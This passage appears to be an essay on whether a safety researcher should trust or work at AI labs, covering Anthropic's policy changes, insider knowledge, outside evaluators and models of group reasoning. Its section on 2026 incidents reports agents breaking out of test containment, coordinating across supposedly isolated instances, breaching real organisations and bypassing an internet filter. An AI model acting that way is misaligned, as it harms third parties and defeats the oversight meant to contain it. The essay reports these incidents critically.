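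Samin also argued that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their changes of mind would go in various directions, but that these changes nearly always made the company more like its competitors. If five independent changes were each equally likely to tighten or loosen its standards, the chance that all five would loosen them would be only 1 in 32. But the changes weren't independent, because a faster race could have pushed every decision the same way. Samin was also collecting examples of loosening, and a full list would have to include the stronger protections that Anthropic introduced in May 2025.

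Richard Ngo, who had defended deferring to Yudkowsky, objected that calling Anthropic "untrustworthy" meant little without a comparison. He asked whether Anthropic was worse than other labs, companies in general or a stated standard, and how Samin distinguished deception from a change of mind. He advised people to use Samin's post as a collection of links and ignore most of its interpretation. He also disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares.

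An Anthropic employee replied that he had a lot of non-public information pointing in very different directions. He called one of Samin's claims about SB 1047 complicated and two false, saying that Anthropic had wanted to replace a bill that couldn't become law with a weaker one that could. He had also written down what would make him resign. Another reader replied that, since he gave no details, he was asking people to defer to his judgement, which the reader thought was fine as long as he admitted it.

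One employee listed some of these conditions, including a serious or wilful violation of the scaling policy, or misleading the public about it. The first condition is weaker than it looks, because a company can avoid violating the policy by rewriting it first.

One commenter summed up the case by saying that either Anthropic's leaders still reliably pursue the company's mission, or they have stopped and are persuading their staff that they haven't. Samin replied that this wasn't his view. Another commenter thought it left out a much more plausible explanation, which Samin called closer to his own. Leaders might sincerely pursue the mission but still have biased beliefs about how to do so, describe events in ways that flatter them, and lose track of some promises in a busy organisation. The researcher should take this possibility seriously, because meeting a leader who is sincere wouldn't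 rule it out.

Much of the argument also depended on how dangerous people thought AI was. One commenter had changed his mind about Anthropic after lowering his estimate of the risk. He wrote that if catastrophe is unlikely, the company has done a lot of good by showing that the best model can also be the best behaved, but if catastrophe is likely, that hardly matters, because Anthropic has also raised the standard its rivals have to beat. So two people can agree about every broken promise on Samin's list and still disagree about whether to work at Anthropic.

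### Karnofsky's reasons for working at Anthropic

In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karnofsky said that humanity was handling advanced AI about as badly as possible, although he gave roughly even odds that things would go well anyway. He thinks Anthropic can compete to win while still putting safety first. He also thinks a company at the frontier can reduce risk by developing safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, trying out rules that governments might later impose, and gathering evidence about what the most advanced systems can do.

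He also rejects the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to slow down but nobody dares to go first. He thinks many people at other labs don't want to slow down at all. If Anthropic stopped, they would be pleased to have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. The world would then lose its most careful competitor and gain very little time.

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky says AI safety now offers many concrete projects with clear goals, whereas people in the field used to mostly theorise or try to persuade others to care. This helps the researcher, who could check whether the team that wants to hire her has such a project. But the case for the company as a whole still depends on predicting what its rivals would have done without it. Karnofsky is well informed, but he is married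 to Anthropic's president and helped write the policy he is defending, so she should discount his conclusion more than his arguments.

### Accidents and pauses in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

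On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dated the earliest of these tests to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Outsiders had trusted OpenAI and Anthropic to keep dangerous tests contained, and both had failed. These failures are better evidence about the companies' competence than about their honesty. OpenAI's victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did, which counts against the company's monitoring.

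Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), even though it had dropped its formal commitment to pause six months earlier.

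In August the programmer Simon Willison shared a passage in which Amodei blamed the public's dislike of AI on "a crisis of trust" and argued that ordinary people have suspected companies, governments and the tech industry for decades (Willison, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside the labs, for companies to coordinate on the speed of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment.

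Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. Amodei had asked the companies to slow down together and hadn't promised that Anthropic would do so alone, a position Karnofsky had also taken in February. The release was consistent with Amodei's essay, but it shows that the essay placed no limit on Anthropic's own pace.

During a training run on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then announced another pause, covering all other training and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably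 stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions count against the simplest cynical view, that a lab will never give up a release for safety. They are weaker evidence that a lab would stop before something went wrong, because most followed an embarrassing incident, and OpenAI will decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Outside pressure was also growing. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House agreement, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. The next day a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an investigation of leading labs, and on 5 October the New York City Council heard testimony from current and recently departed lab staff.

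### Where the trust was misplaced

Leaders who go back on an assurance because circumstances have changed can usually say what changed and warn the people relying on them. OpenAI did neither about the computing power it had pledged to its superalignment team. If Fortune's report is right, trust in that pledge was misplaced. Trust in the board's power to overrule Altman was also misplaced, though nobody had to lie, because people had read the company's legal documents but overlooked who could quit. The breaches of 2026 likewise showed that outsiders had trusted the labs too much to contain their own tests.

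Version 3.0 is the change to Anthropic's policy that is easiest to attribute to changed circumstances. The company gave its reasons and acted before it reached the levels it couldn't handle. But Karnofsky wrote that the revision mainly corrected design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation weren't new. On his account, the company had learned that it had promised too much. People who trusted it to try hard to meet its own standards got much of what they expected, but those who trusted it to stop did not. The earlier changes are harder to excuse because Anthropic did so little to point them out.

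Without a record of what Amodei said, nobody outside those conversations can tell whether the frontier episode was a broken assurance, a change of strategy or a misunderstanding. The value of the 2017 grant and of Anthropic's founding is also unclear, because it depends on how OpenAI would have behaved without Karnofsky on its board and how the race would have gone without Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure named Karnofsky, Christiano and the two Amodeis. Three of the four later worked at Anthropic. They may have learned from OpenAI how a safety-minded lab goes wrong, or they may be making a similar bet with more at stake. If the researcher's advisers trust Anthropic because they trust these three, she should ask what the three now think they got wrong about OpenAI.

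## What do lab insiders know, and how far can they say it?

The lab employee who advised the researcher has used models and read documents that she hasn't. When he tells her to take the job, she needs to find out which of his reasons come from what he has seen at work and which come from public arguments she can read herself. She also needs to know whether he would tell her about something alarming, because contracts, shares and friendships affect what people say about their employer.

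### What staff can see

Lab staff use some models that never reach the public. METR spent about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026 analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. Outsiders couldn't use the models behind this acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

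Some staff also see franker estimates than the company publishes. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the company's central estimate in a private version of the report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. The public wording may have been accurate, but most readers would have inferred a slower pace than the private figures suggested.

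Employees can learn about accidents that never become public. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, but if even a quarter of them are right, people inside the company could have known about 20 incidents. Still, insiders may not notice an incident right away, since OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

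Insiders also see how leaders behave and hear what colleagues argue about. Leike's complaint that his safety team couldn't get enough computing power reached the public only when he resigned. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers express stronger fears in private than they do to the press (quoted in Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*). Only someone who had heard those conversations could report them, but readers can't check his account because he didn't name the speakers.

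### What their position doesn't show them

An employee of one lab is an outsider at the others. The case for working at a safety-minded company depends heavily on what its rivals would do without it, but most of its staff learn about rivals from the news, rumours and people who have changed jobs. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, staff may be least reliable on the claim about rivals that supports their company's strategy.

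Most staff don't have much insight into governments either. A researcher who trains models won't usually know what ministers have been told or which rules they would accept. Many employees may not even know what their company's lobbyists say. When Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic, he wrote that he didn't know the details of its policy advocacy.

Even people with full access can be unsure how to interpret the evidence about a lab's own progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising at only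 about 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two figures measure different things, since people can write code much faster without improving the models at the same rate, but anyone who heard only the first would probably overestimate the second.

METR (2026) had already warned about this kind of evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

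Lab staff can't observe what the world would be like if their lab didn't exist any more than outsiders can. When the employee says that the company does more good than harm, he is reasoning mostly from public information, as the researcher is.

### Contracts and the law

Until 2024, former OpenAI staff could lose a lot of money for criticising the company. In May of that year, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to disparage it or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though he said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Altman said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat. OpenAI then promised not to take back anyone's vested equity, dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former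 employees from them.

The secrecy of the agreements did as much harm as their ban on criticism, because an outsider who heard no complaints from former staff couldn't tell whether they were content or had signed an agreement not to criticize the lab.

Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, but hadn't tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was removing the terms from its standard agreements. He added that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

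Staff at both companies must still keep trade secrets, and evidence about safety is often commercially valuable. For example, an unreleased model's test scores show both how dangerous the model might be and how far ahead the company is.

In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them much, because it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers they worried about were legal.

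California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not silence or punish these employees if they have good reason to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law protects them when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate, and the largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. These provisions don't protect an employee who posts the same information online or tells the researcher about an unpublished accident over dinner.

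So she shouldn't assume her adviser can speak freely just because his employer has dropped its worst contracts. She could ask him whether he has signed anything that would stop him from criticising the company, and whether there are subjects he can't discuss.

### Money, friends and the people who stay

People who are free to speak may still have strong reasons not to. In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, written for readers who already worry about AI but don't know the field's inner circles, Brangus says that Anthropic staff earn millions of dollars, own shares worth millions and have made many close friends at work. To conclude that they should quit, they would have to believe that they and their friends are mostly making the world worse. Brangus thinks selling out usually feels like working on a mission with friends and being practical about it, and rarely like taking a bribe.

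Employees' financial stake became a more pressing issue in autumn 2026. In early November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what KSL said could be the largest such sale ever. An employee who issued a public warning just before the sale could have lowered the value of their own savings.

Departures also change which opinions a visitor to a lab hears. Suppose 200 safety researchers join a lab, and 60 of them come to doubt that the company does good. If half of the doubters leave within two years, along with a tenth of the others, 156 people remain, 30 of them doubters. The share of doubters falls from 30 to 19 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

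Brangus writes that some people who join labs to reduce the danger later decide it is smaller than they had thought, "probably partially for good reasons and partially for terrible reasons". The researcher can't easily tell the good reasons from the terrible ones. A colleague's experiment might have reassured her adviser, or he might have grown tired of being frightened by his own work.

### Why outside groups may hold back

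She could turn to independent safety groups, but many of them need something from the labs. People who study how large models work benefit from access to them, which labs sometimes grant before release. Many people in AI safety have told Brangus that they criticise labs less in public to keep good relations with them. Readers then misinterpret their silence. Some respected friends of Brangus have found that people assume they greatly admire anyone they don't criticise. Praise causes a similar problem, because Anthropic's employees sometimes cite an outsider's praise for one decision as evidence that the whole company is good.

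METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. This ties METR to the labs less than a fee would, since its staff don't get richer if a lab does well. They would still find it hard to do their work if every lab denied them access.

Donations could create a stronger tie. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and if much of the money goes to AI safety, some of the groups that judge Anthropic will depend on people whose fortunes came from it. One critic of this arrangement proposed a test for harm. If the money distorts the field, groups that call for binding limits on the labs should grow more slowly than others over the next five years.

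### Carlsmith's account of joining Anthropic

Carlsmith's November 2025 statement is the fullest public account by someone about to join a lab. He wrote it shortly before he started at Anthropic, so it contains little inside information. It is valuable because he recorded his reasons and doubts before the job could do much to change them. He showed the text to the communications teams at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic before publishing it, but said he was speaking only for himself.

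Anthropic had hired him to help design Claude's character, including the document that sets out how the model should behave. He thought the document's wording could matter because a system could cause a catastrophe while following its instructions, like King Midas getting exactly what he had asked for. The wording could also affect other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power. He still took seriously the objection that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such a document, so improving it won't help much. After years of writing about AI from a distance, he also wanted to see how companies develop it.

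Before accepting, he spent a good deal of time working out terms for his public writing. Anthropic must approve anything specifically about his work there. He can publish on other subjects, including AI, without approval as long as he makes clear that he isn't speaking for the company. He still planned to keep its communications team informally updated. If he couldn't write roughly what he wanted to, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

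These terms are generous, but Anthropic kept control over what he writes about the subject he will have the most inside knowledge of, so he can write most freely about questions where his job gives him less of an advantage.

Carlsmith conceded that the job could affect what he says and what he believes:

- Informal social pressure could restrict him even where his agreement doesn't.
- Readers might treat his opinions differently because of his employer, which could discourage him from writing at all.
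- The company could turn out to be an echo chamber, and people easily absorb the views of those around them.
- His salary and shares could make him reluctant to push for things that would hurt the business.

He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see its shares lose value. But he wouldn't promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues'. He saw no strong reason yet to distrust his future conclusions. Refusing to make that promise is reasonable, because someone who won't learn from colleagues wastes much of the benefit of being there. But it also means that if he later becomes more favourable to Anthropic, he and his readers will find it hard to tell whether learning or social pressure changed his mind.

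Parts of the statement went against his new employer's interests. He thought the technology that such companies build had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important role in that. He believed that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He wrote that there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and that he wished he were more confident it would.

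It's reasonable to believe he meant this, but it was easier to say at Anthropic than it might have been elsewhere, because Anthropic's leaders also talk about catastrophe. His most useful remark for the researcher may be that he wouldn't feel obliged either to defend the company or to speak out whenever he disagreed with it. She therefore can't treat his silence about one of its decisions as approval.

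### "Anthropic Is Not Your Friend"

Brangus and Carlsmith both consider Anthropic better than some of its main competitors, and both think that working there can distort a person's judgement. But Brangus objects to judging the company by comparing it with its rivals. Brangus imagines four companies that are each opening a portal to let in beings cleverer than humans, and that all admit this could go very badly. Brangus argues that even if one of them sometimes lobbied for portal regulation, the right response would still be to ask how any of this was legal.

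Carlsmith accepts much of this. He wrote that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company to build superintelligence with what people know now. He compares Anthropic with its rivals because he is asking where he can do the most good while those rivals carry on. The comparison is relevant to the researcher's choice of job, but it doesn't help her decide whether to believe what the lab tells her, because a company can be more honest than its competitors and still not be honest enough.

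Brangus also thinks that trust is the wrong attitude to have towards a company. Anthropic has many departments with different incentives, and its leaders disagree about strategy. On this view, some parts of the company will do the right thing even when it goes against their own interests, while others will predictably break promises and mislead people. The leaders' integrity is worth tracking because they have so much influence, but it isn't the same as the company's. Brangus says people shouldn't join on the belief that Anthropic is a trustworthy organisation on their side, but doesn't tell them never to work there.

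The essay relies mostly on Brangus's conversations and impressions. Brangus refers to lies about commitments on scaling but doesn't describe a particular lie. Brangus also has the impression that people inside Anthropic frown on open and extreme criticism of the company, but in September 2026 two current employees publicly agreed with a colleague who had just resigned in protest. If staff are badly placed to judge their company, their praise counts for less, but this doesn't show that they are wrong.

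### How much praise and warnings are worth

The rule for how far to shift one's view after hearing one adviser also applies to these pressures. Suppose 95 per cent of a company's staff would praise it if it were safe, and 80 per cent would praise it even if it weren't. Praise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, in favour of the company being safe. Suppose also that 15 per cent would warn the public if the company were unsafe, and 3 per cent would do so if it were safe. A warning then has a ratio of 0.15/0.03, or 5, in favour of the company being unsafe.

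| What one employee does | If the company is safe | If it is unsafe | Chance that it is safe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises it | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Gives no public warning | 97% | 85% | 53% |
| Warns the public | 3% | 15% | 17% |

These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever people risk more by warning than by praising. Lawyers have long given extra weight to statements people make against their own interest, because few people say such things without a reason.

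The ratio of 5 applies only if the researcher picked the employee in advance, not if she waits to hear from anyone at all. In a company with 100 staff who decide independently, the chance that at least one will give a public warning is 95 per cent if the company is safe, and almost 100 per cent if it is unsafe. A warning from somebody therefore has a ratio of only about 1.05. She would learn much more from the number of people who gave one, which on these figures would average 3 in the safe company and 15 in the unsafe one.

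### The resignations and the letter

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). Other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety before him, but presumably after their shares had vested. Coxon also still owned shares in OpenAI when he criticised it.

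This makes his warning strong evidence that he believed it. But he also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would have to cut corners if it stayed under pressure to race. The researcher should take his opinion seriously because he had seen both companies from inside, but his resignation is weak evidence about whether Anthropic had already broken its own rules.

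Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Saying this while still working for the company carries some risk. But Hubinger stayed, and Carlsmith had named him as someone whose safety work there seemed worthwhile. Well-informed people who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about whether to work there.

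In July 2026 lab employees had also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The companies endorsed it, so employees risked much less by signing than by resigning or contradicting their employer. If 60 per cent of staff would sign such a letter at an unsafe company and 50 per cent at a safe one, each signature would have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the same as praise. One critic thought the wording was so noncommittal that lab leaders could support it without openly contradicting anything they were doing. The letter did show outsiders that worry about the pace extended beyond the few people who had resigned.

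### Checks by outsiders

The researcher would depend less on anyone's testimony if people without shares in the labs could examine the same evidence. METR has done some of this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. After the Hugging Face attack, METR investigated what OpenAI's agents had done, then began investigating the breaches by Anthropic's models. It proposed that such investigations include reading the agents' transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour.

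METR has also disagreed with the companies in public. Its May review concluded that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These disagreements make METR's approval more informative, because approval from a reviewer who never objects would be no evidence that a company's claims are true.

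Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning about the acceleration, though, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would make the danger worse. This may be true, but a company that only wanted to protect its business would say the same. People who rely on the report are still deferring, but to an organisation with less to gain than Anthropic.

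Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started working with access like an employee's. METR's November reports came from an earlier, separate project. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internal workings). The two best-documented arrangements have quite different terms.

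| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Tools and systems much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material needed to test agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
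| Publishing | No prior approval, but Anthropic can redact some categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence |
| Explaining the limits | METR can describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and missing access affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* noted that Apollo hadn't said when its work would begin. Transluce agreed to a shorter, six-week pilot, in which it will examine OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

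Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that the new arrangements were much narrower. Only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports both sides. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the four groups were good choices and was glad the work was happening at all, but agreed that it fell short of Altman's pledge.

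Some evaluators are also closer to the companies than METR is. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab with which they have other significant business. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* places SecureBio in the lowest of three tiers of evaluator and METR alone in the highest.

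Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. Bank inspectors have legal authority, whereas a lab can end or narrow a voluntary arrangement. The external audits in September's White House agreement are also voluntary. California's lawsuit and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation could force companies to hand over documents, but such cases move slowly and much of the material may stay confidential.

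The researcher can ask how she would reach an evaluator if she joined a lab and saw something wrong. At Anthropic, she could talk to METR's team much as she would to a colleague. At OpenAI, unless she was on the approved list, Apollo's team would have to involve the company before discussing anything of substance with her.

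## Can deference help each member and still harm the group?

If the researcher finds an adviser with better judgement than hers, following him will probably improve her decision. But if everyone else in her community follows him too, the community may become less likely to get the answer right.

Suppose 25 people have each studied whether a lab does more good than harm. Each is right about such questions 65 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A well-known insider is right 80 per cent of the time. If they all adopt the insider's opinion, each person's accuracy rises from 65 to 80 per cent, and a funder who asks all 25 and goes with the majority will also be right 80 per cent of the time. But if they told the funder what they had thought before hearing from the insider, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time.

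The funder loses because she can no longer use what the 25 people found out separately. If they had all read the same essays and made the same mistakes, she would lose little, and the insider's opinion would improve the majority's answer too.

Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, sees the same conflict in information cascades. He compares them to a public goods problem, in which each person does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off.

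### When everyone hears about a bad result

People can run into this problem even if they never defer to anyone. The philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* simulates scientists who share only their experimental results. They interpret the results correctly, but in some cases they do worse when they all hear from one another.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors who are choosing between two drugs. The old drug works for 50 per cent of patients, and everyone knows this. The new one works for 50.1 per cent, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9. The simulation then runs as follows:

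1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better.
2. Doctors who are more than 50 per cent confident prescribe the new drug, and the others prescribe the old one.
3. Each doctor treats 1,000 patients and counts how many recover.
4. Each doctor updates by the rules of probability, using their own results and those of the doctors they are connected to.
5. They repeat this until everyone has given up on the new drug or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

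Doctors who wrongly favour the new drug correct their mistake, because they keep prescribing it and collecting evidence about it. But a mistake in favour of the old drug can be permanent, because once nobody prescribes the new drug, nobody collects more evidence about it.

Suppose one doctor is unlucky and only 470 of her 1,000 patients recover on the new drug. A result at least this bad comes up about 3 per cent of the time. Taken alone, it would lower a doctor's confidence in the drug from 55 per cent to 49, so any doctor less than about 56 per cent confident would stop prescribing it. If all the doctors are connected, they all hear about the result and many may stop at once. If they form a ring, in which each hears only from two neighbours, the others keep testing the drug, and their results may later persuade neighbours who stopped to start again.

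Zollman simulated groups of three to ten scientists, including every possible network among six. Groups with more connections settled on an answer faster but were less likely to settle on the right one. He later gave stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria living in patients' stomachs, and researchers largely dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

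Deference can have a similar effect on a community's strategy. If everyone follows insiders who favour working inside the labs, few people will try to restrain the labs from outside, and the community will learn little about whether that works.

### How much the result depends on the numbers

Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with many other settings, running each at least 10,000 times. They found that a sparse network helps only when the problem is hard, meaning the options are nearly equal, the group is small and each person collects little data at a time. With ten doctors treating 1,000 patients each, the ring's advantage is less than 2 percentage points if the new drug works 51 per cent of the time, and it disappears if the drug works 52.5 per cent of the time.

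Even when the ring does better, it can be much slower. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. The ring reached it in every run, but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

Work on AI labs looks like a hard problem in this sense, since few people work on it, there are few labs to learn from and the evidence doesn't clearly favour any strategy. But the model may not apply to it. The doctors can count recoveries, whereas nobody can count how often a lab has made the world safer. The doctors are also honest. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a related model in which some members try to sway the rest towards a view they favour out of bias, and in that model groups with more connections do better. A community that gets some of its information from companies with a lot to gain may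 be closer to that case. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone knows which real communities the models describe.

They also suggest better remedies than withholding information from people. Some people can keep testing the less popular option, and the community can set a standard for how much evidence it needs before dropping an idea. Everyone can then use all the data.

Any method of keeping several ideas alive has a drawback. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that a community can cause harm by being slow to agree on a theory that works. This matters a lot to people who expect transformative AI within a few years, because they can't wait decades as the ulcer researchers did.

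### Rational people in an irrational group

In 2011 Conor Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and David Danks argued for what they called the independence thesis, which holds that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one. They set out four standards of rationality for learning problems like the doctors' and proved that individuals can meet them when their group doesn't, and vice versa.

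In the fully connected network, each doctor responds sensibly to the evidence, yet they may all abandon the better drug. Conversely, a doctor who ignores the evidence can help the group. Imagine adding a stubborn doctor who would prescribe the new drug forever, even if it were worse. On his own he would be a bad doctor, but his colleagues would always have new results to learn from, so bad luck couldn't make them give up on a good drug forever.

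So the researcher may be right to defer about the job even if it would be bad if everyone in her position did the same, and a community can't judge how well it is thinking by checking that each member is being reasonable.

### What people lose by seeing each other's guesses

How much a group gains by averaging its guesses depends on how varied they are:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

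Here, a guess's error is its squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from the group's average. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess before and after hearing from one another.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 60, 90 and 120 | 85, 90 and 95 |
| Group's average | 90 | 90 |
| Average individual error | 700 | 117 |
| Diversity | 600 | 17 |
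| Error of the average | 100 | 100 |

Two of the three people improved and nobody got worse, but the group's average is no better. The guesses used to range from 60 to 120, which included the truth, but now they all fall below it, so an outsider is worse off.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, found much the same with 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles, in 12 groups of 12, and answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every guess within 40 per cent of the truth, with more for closer guesses. Between guesses, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's guesses for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

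When students saw other people's guesses, their own moved much closer together, but the group's collective error hardly changed. The researchers also scored how central the truth was among each group's 12 guesses, from 6 if half the guesses fell on each side of it to 0 if it lay outside their range. Seeing other people's guesses lowered the score by about 1. It also made students more confident, even though their group's guesses had become a less reliable guide to the truth.

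Nobody in the experiment could argue, pull rank or win approval by agreeing. People in a real community can do all three, so they might converge even more. But the collective error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average. Most guesses were too low, but a few huge ones had pulled the average far above the truth, so students who moved towards the average often moved towards the right answer. On easier questions, seeing other people's guesses did less damage.

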